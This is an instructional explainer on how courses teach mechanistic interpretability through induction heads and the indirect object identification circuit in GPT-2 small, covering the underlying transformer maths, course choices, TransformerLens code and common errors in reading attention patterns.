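# Induction heads and indirect object identification in GPT-2 small as classroom circuits

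## The two circuits and the terms needed to follow them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. Researchers try to recover an algorithm that a person can follow from the network's learned weights. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code. Courses usually teach the subject through two worked examples. One is the induction head, a component that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The other is a larger mechanism in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This mechanism completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

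The exercises on both circuits assume some knowledge of the transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 and most later language models use. In BlueDot's *Unit 2*, part of an AI safety course, students build and train a transformer before they study induction heads, and the Mary and John circuit is optional after that. In the problem set from Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, learners start by describing the architecture and then a single attention head, matrix by matrix.

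### From text to scores

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries. A space is normally part of the token after it, so " Mary" with a leading space and "Mary" without one are different tokens. A less common name may split into several tokens without the space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which is one token, and "Ralph", which splits into "R" and "alph".

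At every position, the model produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For the Mary and John sentence, only the scores at the last token matter. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a teaching notebook for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, prints these scores for a similar sentence that opens with "After", names John before Mary, and has John give a bottle of milk instead of a drink. As the next token, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, while " John" has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.5%.

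A single logit means little by itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. We therefore use the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Here it is 2.74, so the model gives " Mary" roughly fifteen times the probability of " John" (e^2.74 ≈ 15.5). The logit difference leaves out every other candidate, including " the", which scores slightly above " John" in this example.

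### The residual stream, the layers and GPT-2 small

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each made up of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits.

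Because the layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector at a position is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one component adds stays there for all later ones unless one of them adds its negative.

Layer norm and biases complicate this picture in code, though written derivations often leave them out. Layer norm normalises a copy of the vector before each attention layer and each MLP reads it. As the forum post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* points out, no layer norm acts on the stream itself until the very end. Biases are constants that the query, key, value and output steps inside attention each add.

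Students will see three different parameter counts for GPT-2 small. Radford, Wu and colleagues listed 117 million in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2. OpenAI later corrected this to 124 million, which is also the figure on Hugging Face's model page, *GPT-2*. The TransformerLens notebook gives 80 million. That figure probably covers only the layers, since the embedding table holds 50,257 × 768 numbers, or 38.6 million, and leaving it out brings the total down to about 85 million.

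OpenAI trained GPT-2 small to predict the next token in about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The model received no specific training in working out who gave a drink to whom, so whatever mechanism it has for the Mary and John sentence came from this general training.

### Inside one attention head

Only attention heads, not MLPs, can move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Heads are usually named by their layer and their number within it, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9, which TransformerLens writes as L9H9. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its result to the stream.

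A head writes to a destination position after reading from source positions, which can only be the destination itself or earlier tokens. For destination i and source j, with x_i standing for the (normalised) residual stream at position i, the computation is:

```
score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √64
A(i, j)     = softmax of score(i, j) over all j ≤ i
write(i)    = W_O W_V Σ_j A(i, j) x_j
```

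W_Q turns the destination's 768 numbers into a query of 64 numbers, and W_K turns each source's 768 numbers into a key of the same length. The better a key matches the query, the higher the score. Softmax converts the scores for each destination into weights that add up to 1, and the grid of weights for all destinations and sources is the head's attention pattern. W_V turns each source's 768 numbers into a value of 64 numbers. W_O expands the weighted sum of the values back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at the destination.

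Elhage and colleagues omit the division by √64, which is 8. TransformerLens applies it by default, as the settings in *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig* show. A student who calculates a pattern by hand from the shorter formula will get scores eight times too large and a pattern much more sharply peaked than the one on the screen.

W_Q and W_K affect only the attention pattern, and W_V and W_O affect only the head's output given that pattern, so Elhage and colleagues split a head into two circuits. The QK circuit, W_QᵀW_K, determines which positions the head reads from, and the OV circuit, W_O W_V, determines what it writes as a result. To justify the split, they imagine running the model once, saving every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns held fixed. Ignoring layer norm, the logits of an attention-only model are then a linear function of the input tokens,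 so all the nonlinearity was in the attention patterns.

The split also limits what a head can do. Suppose one head helps a small model finish both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" read from the earlier "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to the word at the destination, so the same head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

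In a model with more than one layer, a later head can read what an earlier head wrote through its queries, keys or values. This is called composition, and both circuits depend on it.

### Induction: A B … A predicts B

The induction task is to continue a repeated sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write it as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), meaning that if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model should predict B after the next A. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with working induction heads gives extra weight to "sat", then to "on" once "sat" is added, and continues this way through the phrase.

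The proposed algorithm needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head writes, at each position, the identity of the preceding token. The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and raises the probability of the token at that position.

This works the same way whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head as any head that attends to the right place and boosts the right token on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where grammar and meaning are no help. They also make the much broader argument that such heads account for most of a model's ability to use its context. They rate their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models. The classroom exercises rely only on the narrower claim about copying.

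### Indirect object identification: Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the second task indirect object identification, or IOI. A sentence introduces two names, then repeats one as the subject of a new clause, and the model has to supply the other name. Four positions have standard labels, and a fifth, S1+1, also comes up often. The position numbers below count the start-of-text token that TransformerLens adds before the prompt in its demo; without it, every number is one lower.

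| Label | Token | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | 2 | the indirect object, and the correct answer |
| S1 | John | 4 | first mention of the subject |
| S1+1 | went | 5 | the token after S1 |
| S2 | John | 10 | second mention of the subject |
| END | to | 14 | last token, where the model predicts the answer |

GPT-2 small is good at indirect object identification. Across 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the correct name and the repeated one, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

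Their proposed algorithm finds the names so far, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In the model, some heads detect at S2 that "John" has occurred before, and others carry that signal to END. There, a last group of heads copies the name it attends to. The signal keeps these heads from attending to "John", so they copy "Mary".

The detection happens at S2, even though the model needs the answer at END. The TransformerLens notebook gives a good reason for this. A head at END that puts a weight of 0.3 on each of two "John" tokens writes much the same thing as a head that puts 0.6 on a single "John", so the number of mentions is hard to recover there. The check is far simpler at S2, where a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token. The notebook then describes two ways the model might avoid answering "John": an MLP could erase "John" from the residual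 stream at END, or the signal from S2 could stop the copying heads from attending to "John". Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the second.

The two circuits also overlap. At S2 the current token is "John", and the earlier "John" was followed by "went", so plain induction would predict "went" next. Wang and colleagues found induction heads at work in this sentence, but the rest of the circuit uses them for the information that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared.

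### What counts as a circuit, and as evidence for one

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another, and a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, each at particular token positions. They left the MLPs in place and did not try to explain them, although MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers. An earlier definition, from work on image models, used finer-grained nodes called features, which are directions in the network's internal space that represent some property of the input. Nanda calls the term "circuit" "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined". It can also confuse students because the QK and OV "circuits" are just pairs of matrices inside a single head.

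The graph definition lets researchers test the claim that a subgraph is the circuit for a behaviour. They can replace the output of every head outside the subgraph with something uninformative, run the model and check whether "Mary" still scores higher than "John".

Evidence for such claims comes from observing, attributing or intervening, and the exercises use all three. Observing means recording an internal value and looking at it, as when a student plots a head's attention pattern and sees most of the weight at END fall on "Mary". This is a good source of hypotheses, but it does not establish what the head moved from that position or whether anything later in the model used it. Elhage and colleagues warn that, although the induction head's own attention pattern explains many of the model's predictions, someone relying on patterns alone would misunderstand the previous-token head that makes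 the induction head work.

Attributing splits the logit difference at END into the share that each component wrote there directly. This works because the final vector is a sum, provided the layer-norm scaling is treated as fixed. In the TransformerLens notebook, a few heads account for most of the total, and some of them push strongly towards the wrong name. The method misses indirect effects, which can be large. For example, a head that detects the repeated "John" writes its result at S2, which the unembedding at END doesn't use, so the head's direct share is exactly zero however much the answer depends on it.

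Intervening means changing an internal value during a run and letting the run continue. If replacing a head's output lowers the probability the model gives "Mary", the head had a causal role on that prompt. The size of the measured effect depends on what replaces the output. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name belongs in the gap but removed any information about which name had appeared twice.

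## Why courses settled on these two circuits

A small group of people wrote the papers on these circuits, the software for studying them and the course exercises, and several of them worked on more than one of the three. The tasks are also unusually convenient to teach. But researchers chose indirect object identification partly because they expected to succeed with it, so it is a poor guide to how hard interpretability usually is.

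### From the papers to the exercises

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021 while reverse engineering small attention-only models, and left larger models to a later paper. Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published that paper in March 2022. Neel Nanda, who later created TransformerLens, co-wrote both papers.

The IOI paper, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came out later in 2022. Wang and colleagues wrote that most earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones "with broad strokes", and they wanted to bridge that gap. Students who look it up may find an older abstract that gives 28 heads instead of 26.

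Redwood released its code and a notebook that runs on Google Colab, a service for running Python in a browser. The code used EasyTransformer, an earlier version of TransformerLens. Redwood also trained newcomers. The second run of its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) included a talk on IOI. When the team announced the paper, they invited readers to REMIX, an interpretability research sprint planned for January 2023.

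Nanda did much to make the IOI circuit known, at a time when there were very few worked examples from language models. Nanda's description of *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video with three of the paper's authors, calls IOI "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* includes induction, IOI and a curve-detecting circuit from an image model among its examples of well-understood circuits.

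The paper is difficult for beginners. One forum reviewer who counted it among the best interpretability papers of 2022 still recommended learning the techniques elsewhere. Nanda's *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a TransformerLens notebook, is an easier introduction. In it, Nanda chose to "skimp on rigour" and look for suggestive evidence of the circuit with a few standard tools, leaving out the paper's more involved methods.

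Callum McDougall, founder of the full-time London programme ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), then turned the notebook into exercises for it. McDougall already knew the basics of IOI from the MLAB talk, and wrote the remaining exercises by replicating the paper, mostly over one weekend. Much of the rest of ARENA's first chapter grew out of the MLAB exercises. Other teachers now build on ARENA. In *Finding circuits in language models*, the fifth week of a 12-week course, students patch GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with two ARENA exercise sets as the companion notebook.

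### Courses in 2025 and 2026

ARENA, which ran two cohorts in 2026, still has both circuits on its timetable. ARBOx, a two-week version of the programme in Oxford, devoted a day to each circuit in its second run, according to the schedule quoted in the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. Boston University, Northeastern University and the University of Chicago (UChicago) assign the IOI paper as reading. Stanford's public schedule includes neither circuit. These courses are too few to show how common the two examples are overall.

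| Course | Date | Induction heads | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 8.0 | May–June 2026 | Topic in the interpretability week | Topic in the interpretability week |
| ARBOx2 | Not given | One day | One day |
| Boston University | Autumn 2025 | Olsson et al., 21 October | Wang et al., 16 October |
| Northeastern University | Spring 2026 | Part of a case study on concepts | Main case study, 10 March |
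| UChicago | Spring 2026 | Elhage et al. and Olsson et al., 1 April | Wang et al., 25 March |
| Stanford CS 221M | Spring 2026 | In one sample project | Not on the schedule |

ARENA teaches transformers and interpretability in a single week. For the summer 2026 cohort it kept the two circuits and added activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations, and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output. The week has become crowded, and some participants reported getting through only about half of the material. Interpretability was still the most popular part of the course, chosen as the favourite by 9 of 26 participants, compared with 15 of 29 in the previous cohort.

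The order of the readings varies. Boston and Chicago both assign the IOI paper before the induction heads paper, although the IOI circuit contains induction heads. Chicago also tells students to stop reading Elhage and colleagues just before the section on two-layer models, which introduces induction heads, so its students learn about them mainly from Olsson and colleagues. General courses may teach only induction heads, the simpler circuit. In *Lecture 14* of CSCI 5541, a natural language processing course, Peters uses induction heads to introduce circuits.

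The notes for Northeastern University's *Week 8* contain an error that could lead students to confuse the two circuits. Their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", swaps the usual roles of Mary and John. The instructors say induction could also explain the answer "John" because "John" followed the first "Mary", but the word that followed it was "and". At the final "to", where the model has to answer, an induction head would look back to the "to" in "went to the store" and predict "the".

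Stanford's CS 221M shows that an instructor can teach the main technique without IOI. In *Causal Mediation Analysis*, students copy internal values between "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and the same sentence about the Tokyo Tower. This pair has many of the same advantages as the Mary and John sentence, since the prompts differ in one detail, the answers are single words, and the measure amounts to a logit difference between "France" and "Japan". For the final project, students replicate a key figure from a paper of their choice, and one of the three sample walkthroughs in the instructions is on induction.

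### What makes the tasks practical

Both tasks can have a single-token answer, so a student can score the model by comparing two numbers at one position. If names split into different numbers of tokens, the prompts no longer line up, and any code that reads a fixed position breaks. The TransformerLens notebook avoids this by using only single-token names and keeping them in the same positions.

Students can also generate as many prompts as they like. For induction, they repeat a random sequence of tokens. For IOI, they fill in a template with names, a place and an object, and they make the comparison prompts by filling the same template with three different names. A student studying how a model writes a persuasive essay would have no similar way to generate prompts and no obvious way to score the results.

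GPT-2 small is free to download, and its parameters take up only about half a gigabyte, so it fits easily in the memory of the graphics processors that Colab provides for free. Low computing needs were one of McDougall's criteria for a good set of exercises. A small model also runs quickly, which suits Nanda's aim in designing the library. He wanted to keep the wait between an idea and its result as short as possible, so that research feels like play.

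Published answers also help. A student who finds that head 9.9 attends to "Mary" can look it up in the paper, and a teaching assistant can tell whether an unexpected result is a bug or a discovery. Induction also leads naturally into IOI. A student has only two heads to follow in induction and can work out most of the circuit from attention patterns and weights. The IOI circuit is much larger, and students have to intervene on the model to find many of its heads.

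### Streetlight interpretability

When Redwood's researchers announced the paper, they said they had chosen a task in a bigger model than the usual toy ones, partly to look for evidence that the mechanistic interpretability of large language models "wasn't doomed". A real language model is harder to study because it has many other behaviours, but they expected the lessons to carry over better to more capable models.

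The IOI researchers chose an easier task to make up for the harder model. IOI is clearly defined and algorithmic. They reasoned that a model has to compute such a task in discrete steps, so it is more likely to use discrete components, and a single circuit is more likely to account for most of its performance. A task that the model handles with loose word associations might involve many mechanisms.

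They called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the old joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that's where he can see. They chose tasks on which they expected to succeed, and warned that IOI was probably unrepresentative of how easy interpretability is in general. They suspected that most behaviours of language models come from large numbers of correlations and rules of thumb spread over many components. Even within IOI, they thought different sentence templates probably use slightly different circuits.

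Courses add a second round of selection. Redwood picked a task that looked likely to yield a circuit, and teachers then chose that task from the few attempts that had yielded one. Students who work through only the published successes never experience a search that finds nothing clear, and may come to expect that every behaviour has a circuit that can be found.

The objection is weaker for induction heads because Elhage and colleagues simplified the model rather than the task. The question for induction is how much of their explanation still holds in larger models with MLPs.

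A course can correct for the streetlight effect by following IOI with a behaviour that nobody has mapped. After the lecture on IOI, students at Northeastern University spend an hour looking for a circuit that processes puns. They write down a hypothesis, score the attention heads with an automated method and test the top five by patching. The instructors then ask whether puns have a clean, minimal circuit or whether the processing is spread over many components.

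### Whether courses should move on

The research groups behind this material have changed direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems.

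Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving safety problems directly. Of its authors, Nanda wrote the demo notebook, Conmy co-wrote the IOI paper, and McDougall wrote the ARENA exercises. McDougall thought a good exercise set should cover an active area of research, and left out causal tracing, a related patching method, partly because it was no longer one. IOI is also a less active area now than when McDougall chose it. For much the same reason, one participant in ARENA's summer 2026 cohort asked whether the course should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability.

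This is a good argument against spending a career on circuits like IOI, but a weaker one against spending two days on them. Lindsey also describes investigations into what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and anyone who joins that work will probably need to know how to record a model's activations, change them and judge whether the change means anything. Stanford's example suggests that students could learn these skills on other sentences, so the need for them isn't enough to decide which circuit to teach.

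Another objection applies to taught exercises in general. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant and teaching assistant argues that new researchers mostly lack practice in designing experiments, setting up infrastructure and deciding what to try next. ARENA's exercises are small and self-contained, each with one right answer and prewritten tests. The author would replace them with four week-long research sprints after an introductory week, and would test applicants on the notebooks before they arrive. Another past participant agreed in the comments, writing that solving the set problems had done little to improve their own research and that AI coding agents can now handle many of the details that fill the notebooks.

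A member of ARENA's staff replied that sprints would be welcome as an addition. Many programmes already offer research experience, but relatively few teach the technical groundwork, which people struggle to learn from the notebooks alone. Sprints might also need more teaching assistants, since beginners get stuck in more ways without prepared material. Another commenter calculated that a disciplined person doing one notebook a fortnight would need most of a year to qualify.

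The staff also pointed to their surveys. ARENA reported that participants' average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10 in the summer 2026 cohort. ARBOx participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had helped them develop technical skills. These are self-ratings with no comparison group, so they can't show whether four weeks of sprints would have done more. The proposal's author and the ARENA staff member both said that this was their main point of disagreement and that it is hard to measure.

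Even the critics would probably keep some of this material. The past participant who saw little benefit to their research still rated the lessons on transformers and a few parts of the interpretability material well above the rest of the course. The proposal's author recommends ARBOx over ARENA as a better use of time, and ARBOx2 spent two of its ten days on the induction and IOI circuits.

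## Reading attention patterns

Students usually look inside a model before changing it, and attention patterns are the easiest part to inspect. arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an unofficial companion to ARENA's notebooks, shows these patterns as interactive plots and as small grids with the weights printed in the cells.

### A small grid

The grid below uses invented numbers for a head that does induction well. The input is a start-of-text token (BOS, for "beginning of sequence"), followed by three arbitrary tokens and then the same three again.

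| Destination | 0 BOS | 1 A | 2 B | 3 C | 4 A | 5 B | 6 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 BOS | 1.00 | | | | | | |
| 1 A | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | | |
| 2 B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | | | | |
| 3 C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | | | |
| 4 A | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.03 | 0.02 | | |
| 5 B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **0.75** | 0.05 | 0.03 | |
| 6 C | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.03 |

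Each row is a destination (the position that reads), and each column is a source (a position that is read from). Row 4 is the second A, and its largest weight, 0.80, is in column 2, the first B. In papers and code, destinations are often called queries and sources are often called keys.

The upper right is blank because a causal mask hides later positions. Softmax makes every row add up to 1, but columns have no fixed total, and column 0 adds up to 3.92 here.

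The weights in each row sum to 1, so they depend on each other. Suppose a head at the end of the Mary and John sentence can attend only to " Mary" and " John", and gives each a score of 2 before softmax. Each then gets a weight of 0.5. If the score for " John" drops to 0, the weight on " Mary" rises to 0.88, although the score for " Mary" is still 2. A student comparing two patterns should therefore check the scores as well as the weights.

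### The same grid in CircuitsVis

The notebooks draw these grids with CircuitsVis, a plotting library by Alan Cooney. This code shows all twelve heads of layer 9 on the Mary and John sentence:

```
import circuitsvis as cv
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
tokens = model.to_tokens(
    "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to")
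logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, remove_batch_dim=True)

cv.attention.attention_patterns(
    tokens=model.to_str_tokens(tokens[0]),
    attention=cache["pattern", 9])    # [head, destination, source]

cache["pattern", 9][9, 14, 2]         # head 9.9, from END to " Mary"
```

The plot has one grid per head, and darker cells mean larger weights. Hovering over a cell shows its exact value, and hovering over a token shows everything that position attends to. Clicking locks the selection, according to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

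A few patterns of dark cells are common. The last column of the table below shows which cell in the row for the second "John", at position 10, would be dark under each pattern.

| Motif | Where the dark cells lie | Row 10 reads |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | One step left of the diagonal | 9, the comma |
| Current token | On the diagonal | 10, itself |
| First token | Down the first column | 0, BOS |
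| Duplicate token | At the earlier copy of the current token | 4, the first "John" |
| Induction | One place after that earlier copy | 5, "went" |

Duplicate-token and induction heads rarely produce a clean line on ordinary text because the distance between repeated tokens varies. The second "John" comes six positions after the first, so its induction cell is five places left of the diagonal. The final "to" comes eight positions after the earlier "to", so its induction cell is seven places left. Teachers use a repeated random block because it makes all these distances equal, so the cells line up as a stripe.

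### Where the stripe falls

If a block of N tokens appears twice in a row, the earlier copy of the token at destination d is at d − N. An induction head reads the token after that copy:

```
source = (d − N) + 1 = d − (N − 1)
```

The stripe is therefore N − 1 places left of the diagonal. In the small grid, N is 3, so destination 4 reads source 2, destination 5 reads source 3 and destination 6 reads source 4. With a block of 50 tokens, the stripe is 49 places left of the diagonal.

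The induction score is the average weight on the stripe over the second copy. A head that always reads the expected source scores 1. With no BOS and positions counted from zero, the formula is:

```
score = (1/N) Σ A[d, d − (N − 1)],   for d = N, …, 2N − 1
```

Adding BOS shifts both the destination and the source by one position, so the offset stays N − 1. The second copy now occupies rows N + 1 through 2N. For the small grid, these are rows 4, 5 and 6, and the score is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.75.

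Students may find that their scores differ slightly from someone else's, because programs don't all average the same cells. The table shows five versions of the score, computed on the small grid.

| Cells averaged | Score |
|---|---|
| All rows of the second copy | 0.75 |
| The same, without the last row | 0.78 |
| The whole diagonal, including two cells from the first copy | 0.63 |
| Rows 3 to 5, from forgetting BOS | 0.53 |
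| The second copy at offset N instead of N − 1 | 0.03 |

The first two versions are legitimate. Some people drop the last row because the prompt ends there, leaving no next token to compare with the model's prediction. The third is a shortcut that ARENA's notebook uses. According to arena-in-12-weeks, it usually lowers scores by a few per cent with blocks of 50 and leaves the ranking of heads unchanged. Forgetting BOS also matters less as the block gets longer, since it swaps only one cell out of N.

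Using the wrong offset is a serious mistake at any length, because it measures a different kind of head. The blog post *induction heads* describes a first release that made this mistake. It scored attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is duplicate-token behaviour, and the author announced that it had recovered all five of GPT-2 small's published induction heads. The tests passed because they used the same wrong formula. The author found the mistake two hours later, while trying to explain the calculation in prose.

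The same error appears in teaching material. The explainer *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp* describes the head as attending to "the matching token in the first copy", and the forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* defines the score as attention to the first occurrence of A rather than to the B after it. A student can catch the error by working through the row for the second A in A B C A B C by hand, since that A must attend to the first B.

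With the corrected formula, blocks of 32 tokens and ten trials, the blog post reports scores of 0.93 for head 5.5, 0.90 for 7.10, 0.89 for 6.9, 0.86 for 5.1 and 0.81 for 7.2. The next head, 10.7, scored 0.55. Olsson and colleagues also found a continuum of scores with a clear group at the top, so any cut-off for induction heads is partly a choice.

The induction score detects only literal repeats. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for studying heads across a broad range of text, describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. At the second token of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" and raises the probability of a line break. Its output is the same as in ordinary induction, but it matches on a vowel sound, which a test built on identical tokens can't detect. *HeadVis* computes its induction score on ordinary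 text instead of random repeats, so its values aren't comparable with the ones above.

### Rows for columns

arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, another lesson from the same companion course, warns that swapping the two axes "transposes the story". In the Mary and John sentence, the weight at row 14, column 2 is how strongly END reads " Mary". Row 2, column 14 would be " Mary" reading a token that comes twelve places later, which the mask forbids. An unexpected zero from `cache["pattern", 9][9, 2, 14]` is therefore a sign of swapped indices. On a plot, the blank triangle should be at the upper right, and rows should add up to 1.

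Once the batch axis is gone, a cached pattern has the order head, destination, source, but cached queries and keys have the order position, head, dimension. Index 4 therefore selects head 4 in the pattern but position 4 for every head in the queries. Printing the shape before indexing prevents this mistake.

A student can also read the wrong row because BOS shifts every later token by one position. By default, TransformerLens adds BOS to text but not to a tensor of token numbers that the student supplies. Someone who counts the words and the comma by hand, starting from zero, would put END at 13, but position 13 in the cached pattern is " drink". Printing the tokens with their positions shows which row is END.

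### Weight on the first token

Many heads put most of their weight on the first token. According to TransformerLens, this is normally how a head simulates being "off", because its weights must add up to 1 and it can't read nothing. Heavy weight on the first token therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the token contains something important. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports this behaviour in the second layer of a small model, where heads often read the first token if the current token has no earlier copy. The first three token rows of the small grid imitate this.

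A student can check whether an attention weight matters by measuring how much the head writes from each source. Suppose a head at END puts weight 0.9 on BOS and 0.1 on " Mary", and the vectors it would write from them at full weight have lengths 0.5 and 20. The contributions then have lengths 0.45 and 2, so most of the output comes from " Mary" despite its small weight. Comparing prompts also helps, because attention that moves away from the first token on some inputs shows when the head has found a match.

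This is one reason for adding BOS to short prompts, even though GPT-2's training didn't require it. Without BOS, attention that would have rested on it has to rest on the first real word. For a sentence beginning "Claire and Mary", the logit difference in TransformerLens was 6.75 with BOS and 2.78 without. "Claire" splits into two tokens in both runs, so the split can't explain the drop by itself.

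### What a position holds in later layers

An attention plot labels each position with its input token, but after the first layer the position also holds whatever earlier components have added. TransformerLens calls it an "easy mistake" to assume that a head moves information about the token it attends to. For example, a full stop may hold a summary of its sentence, and a head may attend to it only for that summary.

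Luger and colleagues traced an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. They broke the attention score into pairs of features and found a Zambia-related feature at this seemingly irrelevant "a". An earlier head had read "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written the feature there. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other African countries, it mostly stayed well above that, with a median of 0.27. This fits a head that links a place to something that doesn't belong with it.

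By the middle layers, the position of the second "John" in the Mary and John sentence also holds the signal that the name is a repeat. A head at END that attends to this position could be reading that signal rather than the name, so a dark cell at "John" doesn't mean the head favours "John" as the answer. A student can test such an interpretation by changing an earlier word that might have supplied the information, keeping the source token the same, and checking whether the attention weight changes. The student can also look for earlier heads that move information into the source position.

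### The same pattern with the opposite effect

An attention pattern comes from the QK circuit alone, so it doesn't show how a head affects the output. At END, heads 9.9 and 10.7 both attend to the indirect object, " Mary", but 9.9 pushes the logit difference strongly towards " Mary" and 10.7 pushes it the other way. By TransformerLens' estimate, the direct effect of 10.7 makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. A student looking only at the plots might call both of them copying heads.

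Direct logit attribution is the quickest check, since it shows which name each head's output favours, though it misses indirect effects.

### Naming a head from one prompt

Head 1.4 of ARENA's two-layer teaching model, which has 24 heads and no MLPs, usually gets a strong induction score on repeated tokens. But on ordinary prose it can look like a first-token head, according to arena-in-12-weeks. Both descriptions are right for their inputs. The lesson recommends repeating the test with new random blocks of different lengths, then shuffling the second half. A real induction pattern should persist with the new blocks and weaken after the shuffle.

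GPT-2 small has similar cases. In the corrected scores from *induction heads*, heads 9.9 and 9.6 score 0.49 and 0.47 on random repeats. These two heads also push hardest towards " Mary" in the indirect object identification task. Head 10.7, which pushes against " Mary" in that task, scores slightly higher on random repeats, at 0.55. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 are usually called "name movers", but that label, like "induction head", describes a head's behaviour on a particular kind of input.

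Testing with only one kind of repeat can also hide differences between induction heads. Saanum (2025) gave models three phrases made of the same tokens in different orders, so that a token had a different successor in each phrase. Most of the induction heads studied preferred the successor from the matching phrase. A block that repeats once would not have shown this preference, because each token has only one earlier successor for a head to attend to.

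A description of a head may be incomplete even when it is based on a wide sample of text. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width, and found that it also joins the pieces of long words and of years. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. In their examples, the head seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year in a fixed prompt, the strong attention stopped after 1986.

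### Whether attention counts as an explanation

Researchers debated how much attention weights explain before courses adopted these two circuits. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly recurrent networks, an older design, with an attention layer on top. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If two incompatible patterns give the same answer, it is hard to say that either explains it.

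Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that changing the attention weights separately for each input doesn't produce a model that anyone could have trained. They instead trained whole adversarial models to make similar predictions with different attention, which was harder than changing the weights input by input. They also gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this model more than the adversarial ones, so they contained useful information about the task. On some datasets, though, equal weights for every word worked about as well as learned ones, so there was little for the learned pattern to explain.

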